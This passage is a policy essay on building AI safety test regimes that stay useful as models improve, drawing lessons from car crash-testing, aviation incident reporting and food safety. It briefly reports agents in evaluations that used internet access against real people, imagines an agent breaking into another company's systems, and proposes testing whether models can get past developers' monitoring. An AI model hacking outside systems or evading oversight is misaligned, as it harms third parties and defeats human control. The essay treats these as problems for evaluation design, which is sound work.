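Car safety offers a better model. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars and rates them with stars, published its first results in 1997. Manufacturers complained that its criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo earned them that July. The programme has since made its tests harder every few years, on a schedule it announces in advance, and a car's rating expires after about six years. The manufacturer then loses the right to advertise the stars but still has a duty to build safe cars.

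An AI safety project should make the same distinction. When a test for dangerous capabilities expires, developers should lose the benefit of having passed it but still have a duty to test. If legislators or committees then missed the deadline for an update, developers would be worse off, so they would have a reason to press for one rather than hope the requirement is forgotten.

Companies reasonably object that they need stable rules, since they may spend a year preparing for a requirement. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months only six days before they were due to apply in August 2026, when some firms were already prepared. Planned changes are easier to handle. Carmakers cope with Euro NCAP's changing tests because they know years ahead when the next change will come. AI developers can't have that much notice of a test's contents, but they can know its date, who will write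 it, and how long they will have to comply.

### Build what every version will need

Some parts of a safety project, such as a duty to report accidents, don't depend much on what models can do. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976, and has received more than two million. Aircraft have changed a great deal since then, but the system still works because what counts as a near miss doesn't depend on the type of aircraft. It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Such a system also needs staff to read the reports, and Singer and colleagues say California has to decide at the start how to sort through AI incidents.

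Even a reporting duty can be too narrow. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents, but it counts a loss of control over a model as critical only if somebody dies or is hurt. A developer whose agent broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not have to report it, unless the case fitted another part of the definition. A duty to report any unauthorised access would stay useful for longer, but it would also produce more reports.

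Testing software also ages slowly. AISI open-sourced its evaluation framework, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect runs a model through a set of tasks, records what happens and scores the results, and evaluators can replace the tasks without rewriting the rest. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard if the British government keeps funding it. In October 2026 AISI added Transect, an open-source tool for following what an agent did during a long test. Shared software makes it cheaper to start a new evaluation body, but a single bug could distort results in several countries.

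Secure test facilities have aged faster. In the tests that AISI had to pause in August 2026, agents had access to the internet because real attackers would have it, and in a few runs they used that access against real people. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI responded by tightening control over internet access, monitoring tests as they run, and changing the tests themselves. A facility that was secure enough for the models of 2024 was inadequate for these, so its designers should expect to strengthen it every time models become much better at hacking.

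Cavanaugh and Camilleri call staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Constant revision is the most likely way to waste their time. For example, a hypothetical evaluation body has 100 technical staff and needs eight people to keep each test suite up to date. It can maintain twelve suites, with four people left to look for new dangers. If AI progress doubles in speed and each suite needs sixteen people, the body can maintain only six. Managers would have to drop the other six, and they should choose which ones before the staff are exhausted.

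Legal access to models also belongs in this group, because evaluators will need it no matter what the models can do, but it is the hardest of these assets to get.

### Write down good practice before making it compulsory

In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury, working with NASA and the US Army, needed to make sure astronauts' food was safe. Testing the finished food would have used up most of it, so they identified the points in production where contamination could happen and checked those. Pillsbury presented the method publicly in 1971. An international food standards body adopted guidelines for it in 1993, and US regulators required it for seafood in 1995 and for meat and poultry in 1996.

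By the time the method became compulsory, companies had used it for decades and regulators knew it was practical. But in 1993, while it was still voluntary, undercooked Jack in the Box hamburgers contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* made more than 700 Americans ill and killed four children. The outbreak led regulators to require the method across the whole meat industry three years later.

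AISI's October 2026 plan follows the same order. Under it, AISI would develop good practice with companies, and that practice could later inform formal standards. In September, the prime minister had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The US body is doing something similar. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI).

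Developers are writing down their own practices too. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documents in which a developer would use evidence to argue that it is safe to continue a training run. OpenAI thinks these documents should be required for the most advanced reinforcement learning, and expects the guidelines to change as it learns more.

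This approach suits subjects like AI testing, where drafters of a formal standard have little established practice to copy. Authors can publish guidance in months and correct it without a legislature's approval.

The drawback is that the companies with the most experience will largely decide what counts as good practice, and they may choose what they already do. AISI depends on those companies for access to their models, which makes it harder to insist on anything they dislike. Voluntary guidance also has the least effect on the developers who most need it. Governments can reduce these problems by announcing at the start when they will decide whether to make the guidance compulsory. AISI's plan and the American draft will do little to establish a standard if governments wait for an accident before deciding.

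### A standard for testing agents, redesigned

Suppose a committee plans to spend 24 months, starting in January 2027, on a standard for testing AI agents before developers use or release them. It first plans to put both the duties and the tests in a single document. If the committee chose the tests at the start, finished on time, and published a new edition two years later, the tests would have to last 48 months. At the recent rate, the time horizon would double 13 times in that period and grow about 10,000-fold, which is too much for any test to remain useful.

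The committee could instead write a core that should last ten years and a test annex that it reissues every six months. Both the design and the figures are illustrative.

| | Core | Test annex |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Who has to test, when, who gets access, what to report, and who may change the annex | Tasks, pass marks, limits on computing, security of the test environment, checks for cheating |
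| First version planned for | End of 2028 | Mid-2027, as voluntary guidance |
| First version with a 45% overrun | November 2029 | September 2027 |
| How long each version must last | About ten years | 12 months, or 15 if the next edition is late |
| Growth in time horizon it must survive | Any, so it can't name a capability | 10-fold, or 18-fold if the next edition is late |
| What would make it outdated | Danger arising somewhere its definitions miss | Models passing the hardest tests |

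The 12 months for the annex consist of three months for outsiders to check an edition after its contents are final, six months as the newest edition, and three more in which developers may still use it, so that companies have time to adapt. Those last three months mean an edition has to survive a tenfold increase in the time horizon instead of a sixfold one. The overlap should be no longer than this, because some developers will always pick the easier edition.

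The core has to keep working if the danger arises somewhere new, so its duties should not depend on a product's release. They could apply whenever an agent can run programs or reach the internet, including during training and internal use. The core should also survive a change of government. An evaluator's right of access is safer in the core than in an annex that officials can rewrite twice a year. To guard against lobbying, the committee in charge of the annex would publish its reasons for every change and hold a consultation before making any test easier. If a new edition of the annex were more than three months late, the old one would expire, and developers would have to justify their own tests to the evaluator until the new one arrived. The committee would also have to issue an early edition if any model passed half of the hardest tests.

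After a typical overrun, the core would be ready in November 2029. By then the annex would be in its fifth edition, if later editions kept to schedule. Developers would have worked with it for two years, so the core's drafters could drop whatever had proved unworkable. The annex's first edition, like any version produced in six months, would very probably come out before its design was outdated.

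Even so, the annex couldn't rely only on longer tasks. At the recent rate, the best models' time horizon would be about four working weeks by June 2027, when its authors settled the first edition. Tasks ten times as long would take a person most of a year, so nobody could time them within a six-month cycle. The annex would also need some tests that get harder as models improve. For example, evaluators could have the strongest available model try to get past a developer's monitoring and measure how often it succeeds. The instructions can stay the same from one edition to the next, because each new model makes the attack stronger.

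Europe couldn't currently produce such an annex as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 spent about seven months in its enquiry and vote and another three waiting for the Commission to cite it, and those ten months are already longer than the annex's whole cycle. The core could be a harmonised standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance, while the Commission's AI Office could publish the annex as guidance without that presumption. If keeping the annex up to date took eight people, that would be more than a fifth of the 36 people in the office's enforcement unit when it got its powers, so the office would probably have to pay outside evaluators to do much of the work.
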